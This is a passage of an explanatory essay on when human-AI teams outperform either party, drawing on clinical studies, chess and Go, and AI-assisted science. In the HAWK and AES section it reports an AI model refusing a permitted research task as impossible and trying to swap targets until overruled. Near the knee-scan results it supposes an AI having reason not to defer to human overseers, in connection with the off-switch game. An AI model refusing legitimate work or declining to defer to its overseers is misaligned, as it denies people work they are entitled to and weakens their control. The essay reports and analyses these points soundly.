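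If that is right, partnership becomes harder as AI improves, because more tasks move from the second row of the table to the third. But the pattern comes from comparing different experiments, so it doesn't establish what would happen if a team replaced its AI with a better one.

### When overruling the AI pays

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, explain the pattern by looking at individual decisions. They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a disease. The person and the AI each give an answer, and someone, usually the person, makes a final decision. Two conditions turn out to matter:

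- **Human correction:** when the final decision follows the human against the AI, the human is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision follows the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than wrong.

Suppose the team keeps any answer on which the person and the AI agree. Its final answers then differ from the AI's only when it follows the person against the AI. Each time the person is right, the team gains one correct answer over the AI, and each time the person is wrong, it loses one. The same reasoning applies to the comparison with the person, so:

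- team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases where the team rightly follows the human against the AI − share where it wrongly does so
- team's accuracy − human's accuracy = share of cases where the team rightly follows the AI against the human − share where it wrongly does so

The first difference is positive exactly when human correction holds, and the second exactly when algorithmic correction holds. So, as Campagner and colleagues prove, a team that keeps shared answers achieves synergy, beating both the human and the AI, if and only if both conditions hold.

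If the AI is more accurate than the person, a team that beats the AI also beats the person. Human correction alone can achieve this, as long as the person is right in most of the cases where they overrule the AI.

Real teams sometimes abandon an answer that the human and the AI share. Both differences must then also include the number of cases where the team is right to do so, minus the number where it is wrong to. Synergy still follows from the two conditions if the team abandons wrong shared answers at least as often as right ones.

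### Knee scans and colonoscopies

Campagner and colleagues apply this to seven clinical datasets. In each study, clinicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. In the knee study, radiologists read MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with help from a real AI tool.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
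|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Followed the human against the AI: right / wrong | 202 / 238 | 954 / 251 |
| Followed the AI against the human: right / wrong | 46 / 21 | 827 / 540 |
| Abandoned a shared answer: right / wrong | 1 / 11 | 245 / 173 |
| Accuracy of the human alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy of the team | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The radiologists overruled the AI 440 times and were right 202 times, or 46 percent. The team lost a net 36 correct answers this way, and another 10 when the radiologists abandoned answers they had shared with the AI. It therefore got 46 fewer diagnoses right than the AI alone, a loss of 3 percentage points. The radiologists rarely deferred to the AI, but they were usually right when they did, so the team did slightly better than the radiologists alone.

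The endoscopists were right in 79 percent of the cases where they overruled the AI and in 60 percent of the cases where they accepted its answer over their own, so both conditions held. They also abandoned answers they shared with the AI more often when those answers were wrong than when they were right, so the theorem's extended version applies. The team beat the AI alone by about 7 percentage points and the endoscopists alone by about 3.

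In about 95 percent of the knee team's cases, the radiologist, the AI, or both had the right answer at the start. But the team was right only 77 percent of the time because it often chose the wrong answer when the two disagreed.

The result is also relevant to the off-switch game, where an AI has reason to defer to a person only if that person judges well enough. An AI that cared only about correct knee diagnoses would have had a reason not to defer to these radiologists. The conflict would have come from the radiologists' mistakes rather than from a difference in goals.

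Three of the seven studies found synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and correction by clinicians failed, though correction by the AI worked in all seven. Campagner and colleagues call this failure a "dominance trap" and suggest that a high-performing AI discourages people from correcting it.

The counts don't support that explanation well. In each of the four failures, the clinicians stuck with their own answer in at least two-thirds of their disagreements with the AI, and the radiologists did so in 87 percent. The endoscopists, who succeeded, did so in only 47 percent. The unsuccessful teams overruled the AI often, including too many times when it was right. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI is more often right when it disagrees with someone, so a person has to choose more carefully when to overrule it.

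### A ceiling on what people can add

A team's accuracy can exceed the AI's by at most the AI's error rate. The knee AI was wrong in 20 percent of cases, so no team could have beaten it by more than 20 percentage points. If the team keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree, the maximum gain is smaller, because the person can correct the AI only when the AI is wrong and the person is right.

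As the AI improves, a person can add less by correcting it, and overruling it becomes riskier. The table assumes 10,000 cases and a person who catches 80 percent of the AI's errors, which would be a very good rate.

| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Largest possible gain | Correct answers the person can wrongly overrule before the team falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 20 points | 1,600 of 8,000 (20%) |
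| 95% | 500 | 5 points | 400 of 9,500 (4.2%) |
| 99% | 100 | 1 point | 80 of 9,900 (0.8%) |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.1 points | 8 of 9,990 (0.08%) |

An AI that is 99.9 percent accurate makes about ten errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who catches eight of them but wrongly overrules one in every thousand correct answers adds about ten new errors, and so does more harm than good. On tasks like these, people will eventually have almost nothing to add to the accuracy of a good enough AI.

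A small gain in accuracy can still be very valuable. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent halves the number of errors, and in air traffic control or cancer screening the remaining errors may be the ones that matter most.

### Making the same mistakes

The most a team can gain is what a perfect partner would add. How much of that gain a real team can reach depends on whether the person and the AI make different mistakes.

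*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies rules that combine two parties' answers using how confident each party is. It finds that when the parties' errors are too strongly correlated, no such rule can beat the better party. If a person and an AI have trouble with the same cases, they tend to disagree on cases where both are nearly guessing, and their confidence then doesn't help to identify who is right. The threshold for correlation depends on how accurate each party is and how well each one's confidence tracks its accuracy. The result doesn't cover discussions in which the parties work out a new answer.

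A related problem is that people can count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 percent. If both do, using independent evidence, it is 83 percent.

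Now suppose the AI has read the same X-ray as the doctor and reached its answer in the same way. Its agreement adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83 percent, so accurate advice may lead them to order a harmful treatment.

Amin and colleagues express the effect of advice as a subtraction:

change in performance = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing it

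A perfectly rational person who knew how the AI's evidence overlapped with their own could never do worse by seeing its advice. For people who ignore the overlap, Amin and colleagues find that the best arrangement depends on how large it is. When the overlap is small, the person and the AI do best together until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, a better one is a useful partner, and a very strong one does best alone. When it is large, the team is never best. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This result comes from a model, and real people could learn to use the AI better.

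People rarely know how far to trust a new system on a new task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone in that position can be certain of gaining from an AI's predictions. If the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the person's, it is enough to know that the predictions contain some minimum of information. If the errors go in the same direction, the person can be certain of gaining only when

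γ < δ × n

Here γ measures the most that the two sets of errors could have in common, δ measures the least that the AI's predictions could reveal about the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's own predictions that is error. An expert with a small n can tolerate very little shared error, so the best experts have the hardest time being sure that the AI will help.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on questions about future events, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried several instructions to make the model think differently from people, but only one produced opposite errors, and only on one of the two sets of questions. When told to be contrarian about the social science experiments,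 the model became less accurate by itself but slightly more useful in combination with people. Training models only for accuracy may therefore not produce the best partners for people.

Some impossibility results use a stricter standard than synergy. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) compares a team with an imaginary judge who picks the better of the two answers in each case. A team that only chooses between those answers can't beat this judge. In the knee study, the judge would have been right about 95 percent of the time. A team could fall well short of that and still beat the AI's 80 percent, so the result doesn't rule out synergy.

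To beat the judge, a team has to produce answers that neither party gave. This can be easy when the answer is a quantity. If a person guesses that a jar holds 90 sweets, an AI guesses 110 and the true number is 100, the average is better than either guess. It is harder with probabilities. If the person gives rain a 60 percent chance, the AI gives it 80 percent and it rains, any forecast between the two is worse than the AI's.

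### Running a shop

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a human-AI team that outperformed both the human and the AI working alone. They had 69 participants play games in which they ordered stock for a shop. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs. Demand could change suddenly, and in one game some deliveries never arrived.

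Baek and colleagues assigned each participant three games, each under a different arrangement. In one, a conventional ordering program made a recommendation and the participant decided. In another, a language model received the program's recommendation and made its own, with reasons, before the participant decided. In the last, the model placed the orders and the participant could give it general guidance every four rounds. Baek and colleagues also ran the program and the model without people.

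| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordering program alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with the program | 0.482 |
| Human with the program | 0.466 |
| Language model with the program, guided by a human | 0.464 |
| Human advised by the language model and the program | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision with the model's advice scored about 10 percent higher than the better of the human alone and the model alone. The human alone already had the conventional program, so the gain came from combining the person with the language model, beyond any help from that program.

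People helped most where the model had missed something about the situation. When deliveries went missing, the program kept counting them as stock on its way. The model didn't always account for this, so participants ordered more to make up for the missing stock. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand and ordered fewer blazers in summer. The same kinds of judgement made the model better than the program, so people and the model could complement each other without entirely different skills, because they didn't always miss the same things.

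People advised by a model can score higher on average than either people or the model alone without any real collaboration, if weak players copy the model and strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues therefore calculated the minimum share of people who must have done better with the model than both they and the model would have done alone. Suppose the better of the two would score 50 or less in 70 percent of cases, but only 10 percent of people with the model's advice score that low. Then at least 60 percent must have benefited. In the study's three games, this minimum was between 30 and 60 percent, but the average benefit per person was clearly positive in only one.

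The gain disappeared when the model had control and people only offered occasional guidance. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way of passing on guidance could change which arrangement works better. The experiment is only one classroom game, but it shows that people can add something even when a language model does a task better than they can.

### What short tasks leave out

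Most of these experiments set the goal in advance, such as diagnosing a lesion correctly or making a profit for a shop, and the AI has no competing interest. A team that does worse than the AI alone is therefore not evidence that the AI is working against people. The patients in the knee study might have been better off with the AI's diagnosis. A team's success also doesn't show that an AI with different goals would cooperate. The experiments help answer whether people remain useful to a capable AI, but only on tasks where the result can be scored.

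Experimenters can't easily count how often a person or an AI is right about what to aim for, because such choices often have no correct answer to check against. For example, a hospital has to choose how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more cancer, and a shop may want to keep staff on even if it earns less.

Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose a human-AI team misreads 30 of 1,000 scans, all with minor consequences, while the AI alone misreads 20, of which 18 have minor consequences and two are missed tumours. If a missed tumour is 50 times as bad as a minor error, the AI's errors do almost four times as much harm as the team's. Vaccaro and colleagues argued more generally in 2024 that including people who prevent rare but very harmful errors can be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate on average.

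They also note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. In those cases, the useful comparison is between people with and without the AI, and on average the AI helps. But it is uncomfortable for a person to be accountable for a decision when the AI is more accurate than they are. A radiologist who makes a mistake will have to explain it, whether they overruled the AI or followed it.

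Experiments that last an hour can't show how people's skills change over years. Workplace trials last longer, and chess players have worked with programs for decades. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known evidence from medicine, a study of colonoscopies. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before.

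That could mean they had lost some of their skill, but there are good reasons to doubt it. The study covered only 19 endoscopists, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced lesions fell significantly. Research on calculators is also somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They add that students still do the reasoning themselves when they use a calculator, while generative AI can do that for them too.

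Aviation may be a closer comparison. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual flying skills, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation and working out what has failed. People need much the same abilities to correct an AI. If those abilities fade, a human-AI team that once outperformed the AI alone could start to do worse than it, even if the AI hasn't changed.

Campagner and colleagues recommend asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's, partly to keep them thinking for themselves. This may help preserve their skill, but it doesn't ensure that they decide well when to overrule the AI. All seven clinical studies used this procedure, and in four of them the human-AI team still did worse than the AI alone.

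## What happened to chess and Go after machines won

Chess players have worked with machines for far longer than the people in these experiments. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it was strictly an opponent, because chess is zero-sum. A year later Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player uses a program to help analyse the game. Strong programs have since become ordinary training tools in chess and Go. People can use a machine this way even though the rules make it an opponent when they play against it.

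### Centaurs

A centaur is a chess team of a human and a program in which the human has the final say on each move. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments were open to people, programs and centaurs. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently came first, ahead of programs that were already superhuman.

Early on, people hoped that programs would calculate tactics and humans would supply the long-range plans. Centaur players credited much of their success to knowing what their programs were good and bad at.

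These were tournaments, not experiments, so they can't isolate what the human contributed. The winning teams may also have had better computers or prepared more thoroughly. The programs of 2008 were much weaker than today's.

### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein recreated the situation in software so that they could run thousands of games. One team member was Maia, a program trained only on human games to play as people do, here at the level of a strong amateur. The other was Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed.

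The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, scoring 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a chess expert (a stronger Stockfish) | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team managed by a trained selector | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 0.80 |

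Settling disagreements at random gave the team a score between those of its two members, so diversity alone didn't help. The team needed a manager who could tell which member to trust.

More chess skill in the manager made little difference. At its strongest setting, the expert would have scored 0.94 by playing the games itself, but as a manager it never got the team above 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it overestimated its teammates. It might approve a sacrifice that wins only if the next ten moves are exact, as if it would play them itself, when Maia and Leela have to play them.

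To train the selector, Shoresh and Loewenstein played the game out from both moves at each disagreement and recorded which move did better. The selector saw only the position, not the proposed moves, so it had to learn what kinds of position suited each member. Its network also learned some chess, giving more weight to pieces under attack although nobody had shown it how the pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a good manager needs some knowledge of the game but doesn't have to know more than the team members do.

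They also looked for a simple rule that a human could apply, using textbook features such as the number of pieces left or king safety. No single feature explained much, and a selector that added the features up chose the same member every time. A complicated combination of the features did produce synergy.

Next, they made the team unequal by replacing Leela with stronger versions while keeping Maia the same. They also strengthened the opponent so that Leela alone would score about half the points. The expert and the trained selector both still improved on Leela alone when the gap between the team members was modest, but neither did at either of the two larger gaps.

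Even then, the oracle beat Leela playing alone. It used the weaker member's suggestions sparingly, which suggests that a weak partner contributes mainly in a few important moves. As in the clinical studies, it is hard to recognise when the weaker partner is right.

However, the oracle's score exaggerates what a real team could gain. It chose by simulating how the game would continue, including the opponent's actual replies, which no manager could do in a real game. Some of its advantage therefore came from knowing those replies in advance rather than from combining two kinds of skill. The experiment also involved no people. Maia shares some human habits, such as favoring captures and checks, but unlike a human centaur, it can't look something up, consult a second program or spend an hour on a difficult position.

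### People and today's chess engines

There is little direct evidence on whether a person still adds anything to a current chess engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi reviewed 84 chess studies published from 2023 to 2026 and found that only seven measured synergy between people and AI, and none of those involved a language model.

They think people have little left to contribute to choosing individual moves, and expect them to contribute more by managing the programs, setting objectives and handling exceptions. This view agrees with the arithmetic of error rates and with the simulated teams, but it is an interpretation rather than a tested result.

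Engines have weaknesses that people can see. Shoresh and Loewenstein point to collections of peculiar chess problems that people can solve by reasoning but superhuman programs get wrong. In Go, researchers trained a program to beat a superhuman one, and it succeeded even though people could easily beat the new program. So a machine can be superhuman in ordinary play and still fail badly in unusual situations. But such a weakness helps a centaur only if the position comes up and the human recognizes it.

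### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A program can also help people by teaching them before a game. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players didn't have, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

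AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, so that some positions lie further along it than others. To find a concept behind a plan, they look for a direction that distinguishes the line of play AlphaZero selects from the lines it rejects. Many directions might do this, so they choose the simplest:

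minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the conditions that define the concept

Here v is the direction, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of its entries. Keeping that sum small pushes most of the entries to zero and leaves only those needed to represent the concept. As a check, Schut and colleagues found directions for familiar chess ideas and shifted the network's numbers along them. AlphaZero then got better at puzzles that required those ideas, so the directions did affect its play.

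The researchers kept a new concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI could learn it from examples.

The grandmasters first attempted a set of puzzles unaided. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

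| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One concept was improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could immediately chase it away, while the grandmaster played the natural developing move. AlphaZero's move lures the pawn forward, which leaves a weakness that makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on this concept, but two out of four afterwards.

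The lesson failed to teach another concept, giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but missed one afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

The percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the four gains amount to about five, three, two and one extra puzzles solved. The later puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Still, the study makes it plausible that a machine can discover something about a game that experts have missed for centuries, and that some experts can then learn it. It doesn't show whether they won more games as a result.

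Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish this kind of help from advice during a decision, because the machine contributes first and the person later plays without it. This is augmentation without synergy, since AlphaZero would still beat the players who learned from it.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee won only the fourth game, which Fortune covered in *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016). He later said AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right and had convinced him he needed to study more.

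Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), examined whether professionals in general had learned from such programs. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move and after the program's own choice:

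quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If the move chosen by KataGo, a Go program, would give a player a 55 percent chance of winning and the human's move gives 52 percent, the human's move scores 97. The average quality of human moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and other superhuman programs appeared.

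Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from every earlier game in their records:

novelty = 60 − the number of the first move that makes the sequence new

A game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50. Novelty jumped after superhuman AI arrived, although it would normally fall over time because the growing record leaves fewer sequences untried.

The new moves also became better. In the analysis that adjusts for differences between players and stages of the game, the moves that made a game new were 0.61 points worse than other moves before superhuman AI and 0.09 points worse afterwards. Other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new ones by 1.11. This doesn't establish that novelty caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues don't claim it does.

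An obvious suspicion is that professionals simply memorised the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked separately at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games had become new, so players could no longer be following a memorised game, but moves 21 to 50 had also improved.
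- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice. These had improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the records, dated just before superhuman AI appeared. If people had been copying new sequences from the machine, their games should now have looked less original, but the measured rise in novelty barely changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players merely repeated whole sequences of AI moves from memory. They don't rule out that players memorised smaller patterns, which is how Go players normally learn openings.

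### A player's objection

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argues that the same data show AI has had little effect on human play. The analysis covers only the first 60 moves because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found no improvement after move 60. A full game lasts about 240 moves, and tuesdaybornwhale considers the later ones more important.

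Early in a Go game, the corners of the board hardly affect one another, and players know standard sequences for each, so a position can be new as a whole even when every part of it is familiar. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's own games, the position became new at move 7, but by move 36 both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. KataGo also often rates ten or more opening moves as almost equally good, and players know many of them. A human move that differs from KataGo's top-rated move, or a reply to such a move, may therefore also come from memory.

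This is a strong reply to the memorisation tests. It also suggests how openings could become more alike while the novelty score rises. If professionals all study the corner patterns that the same program plays most often, their games will become more similar, but different combinations of those patterns will still count as new.

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points of win rate. According to tuesdaybornwhale, an early mistake that loses one point of territory often lowers the win rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. By this rough estimate, the better openings are worth about one or two points of territory per game, a modest improvement that can still decide a close game.

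The evidence about later moves is weaker than tuesdaybornwhale suggests. Win rates change little once one side is far ahead, so the quality score partly hides late mistakes, and players may have got better at this stage without the score clearly showing it. And a professional who plays a better opening from memory is still playing better, even if they can't explain why it works.

The averages also don't show who has benefited. Karlsson, an essayist, first took a graph from the study to mean that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest of the past. He then corrected himself, because the graph shows only the average quality of moves, not how the gains were spread. Anyone with a home computer can now get analysis from a program stronger than any professional, so more people have access to good training. But tuesdaybornwhale knows some people who have clearly learned from AI and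 others who haven't, and describes a constant temptation to stop thinking while using it.

People who cheat with AI are the extreme case. An acquaintance of tuesdaybornwhale reached the top rank on a Go server and explained in detail how he had used an AI program to improve. When tuesdaybornwhale looked through his games, it was clear he had used the program to choose his moves. He and others like him seem to believe they are still making the decisions, although they nearly always play what the program suggests.

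### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo by two games to one, but he had a large head start. People have not caught up with machines at Go, though PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, might suggest they have.

He received a two-stone handicap, so he had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report by 信報, puts his lead at the start of the deciding game at 18.5 points and his estimated chance of winning at 99 percent. That estimate assumes both sides play equally well from then on, so the handicap compensated for the mistakes he would make later.

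The time rules also favoured him. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while he was thinking.

He lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. He opened the second game with a long standard sequence to fill up the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He mostly tried to protect his lead and avoid fights. 羊城晚报 explains that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a group of its stones undefended, a human opponent assumes the program has already worked out the consequences, which makes it hard to challenge even when it might be wrong.

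Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) notes that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. The organisers chose the handicap and time limits to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Three games are too few to tell whether they succeeded, because a player with a one-in-three chance in each game would still win a best-of-three match about 26 percent of the time.

The match is better evidence of how large the gap is than of whether people are closing it. Lee Sedol's 4–1 loss in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie's 3–0 loss in 2017 can't be compared directly with it, because they played without a handicap and against earlier programs. But Go Magic says that AI has had a major influence on how Shin Jin-seo plays, so he was using what he had learned from programs to beat one.

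### A game with a shared score

Chess and Go reward a program for beating its opponent, so they reveal little about how well it would cooperate. A program can master a zero-sum game by playing only against copies of itself, because a strategy that no copy can exploit will also hold up against a person. But learning to cooperate with copies of itself doesn't ensure that a program will cooperate well with people.

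In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn points together by preparing and delivering food. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and colleagues reported that programs trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with people. Such a program learns to rely on its partner's habits. For example, it might expect the other cook to always give way on the same side, and get stuck when a person doesn't. Programs trained with a model of how people play worked better with people.

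*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) describes another solution, which is to train a program with a wide variety of artificial partners, including unskilled ones, so that it has to adapt to different habits. People scored higher with this program than with the alternatives, and they preferred it.

Overcooked is a common-interest game, like the example of a person and an AI checking a report together. The early programs were very good at the game but coordinated badly with people, so skill at a task doesn't guarantee that a machine will be a good partner. The later programs suggest that engineers can train for partnership separately from skill.

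### What games leave out

Each of these programs had a fixed goal that people could state exactly, such as winning the game or delivering the most soup. Nobody had to worry that AlphaGo had learned a slightly different goal, since any difference that mattered would have shown up in its score. The programs also couldn't act outside the game. Unlike Omohundro's imaginary chess robot, a real chess engine can only choose legal moves, so its harmlessness is no evidence about how an agent with a wider range of actions would behave.

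A person who loses to a machine at Go loses the game but keeps their electricity, and the machine has no use for anything they own. The conflict is confined to the rules and ends when the game does, so we can't learn from it how people and machines would share something they both need.

Professional chess and Go have also survived because audiences want to watch people play, and tournaments ban programs during games to keep the contest between people. This reason doesn't apply to most work. A company that needs a contract translated, for example, usually cares only about the translation, so it has no reason to forbid machine translation or to pay a person to do the job less well.

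## Who does what when AI makes discoveries in science and mathematics

Scientists have less reason than chess organisers to exclude machines, so people will keep their place in research only if they add something to it. AI systems have now made enough discoveries for us to examine what people and machines each contributed.

A discovery involves at least four jobs: choosing the problem, finding the idea that solves it, checking the result, and explaining it so others can understand and use it.

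| Case | Chose the problem | Found the idea | Checked the result | Explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein shapes, 2020 | People | People designed a program that predicts the shapes | Laboratories | Nobody, as far as the folding itself goes |
| Hurricane paths, 2025–26 | People | AI | The weather | Forecasters |
| Attack on HAWK, July 2026 | People | AI | AI and people | People |
| Unique Games, October 2026 | People | AI | A proof-checking program | Mostly still to do |
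| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | People | A mathematician and AI | Proof-checking programs, with people checking the statement | Mostly still to do |
| Minimum spanning trees, November 2026 | People | AI | The human authors | The human authors |

### Protein shapes and hurricane paths

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory could take months or years, and for half a century biologists wanted to predict a protein's shape from its chain alone. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 did this for many proteins in a contest called CASP, where entrants predict shapes that researchers have measured but not yet published.

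People did most of the work behind AlphaFold 2's success. They posed the problem, designed the program and measured the roughly 170,000 protein shapes it learned from. Biologists quickly adopted it. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, it said that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2.

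Researchers who use AlphaFold still need laboratories. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. They found that many parts matched remarkably well, but that even some predictions made with very high confidence were wrong in places. AlphaFold also gives a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it. It is the clearest case of AI as a tool, but it is also the oldest one here, and it could do only one kind of task.

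Hurricane forecasters use AI in a similar way. The US National Hurricane Center has consulted AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the center ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people an extra day to prepare.

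But the forecasters don't seem to predict storms' paths better than the model does. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September of the 2026 season, DeepMind's model predicted paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days. The forecasters can see the model's output, so this looks like augmentation without synergy. These results cover only part of one season, and forecasters may accept some loss of accuracy to avoid sudden changes that would confuse people planning an evacuation. They also decide what to tell the public, which measures of path accuracy don't capture.

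### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method of signing digital documents, designed to stay secure even against quantum computers. A team that included researchers at Leiden University developed it and entered it in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST. NIST invites experts to look for flaws in the entries before anyone relies on them, and HAWK had survived two years of this scrutiny.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK's security rests on a grid-like mathematical structure called a lattice. Earlier work had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found. Several copies of the model worked together.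 One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible, another worked out how to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of its appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

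One researcher supervised the work, mostly by giving advice about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices.

A second project shows a more important human contribution. Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic. Claude at first refused to look for anything new because it considered the task impossible, and later tried to switch to an easier cipher. In a few short messages, the researcher told it to keep the target and look for something worth publishing. Within days, Claude found an attack at least 200 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use. The researcher was right to overrule Claude, despite not knowing how to solve the problem. One case doesn't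 show that people are generally good at judging when to overrule an AI, and a better-trained model might not need the encouragement.

The AES attack was also much harder to check than the HAWK attack. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by creating a key and seeing whether the attack recovers it, but no one can run the AES attack, so people had to check the argument behind it. Claude found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in cryptography.

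The attack on HAWK served the people who would have relied on it, even though attacking a cipher sounds adversarial. The same skill could harm people if someone secretly used it against a cipher they already rely on. For now, whether it helps or harms them depends on who is directing the model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

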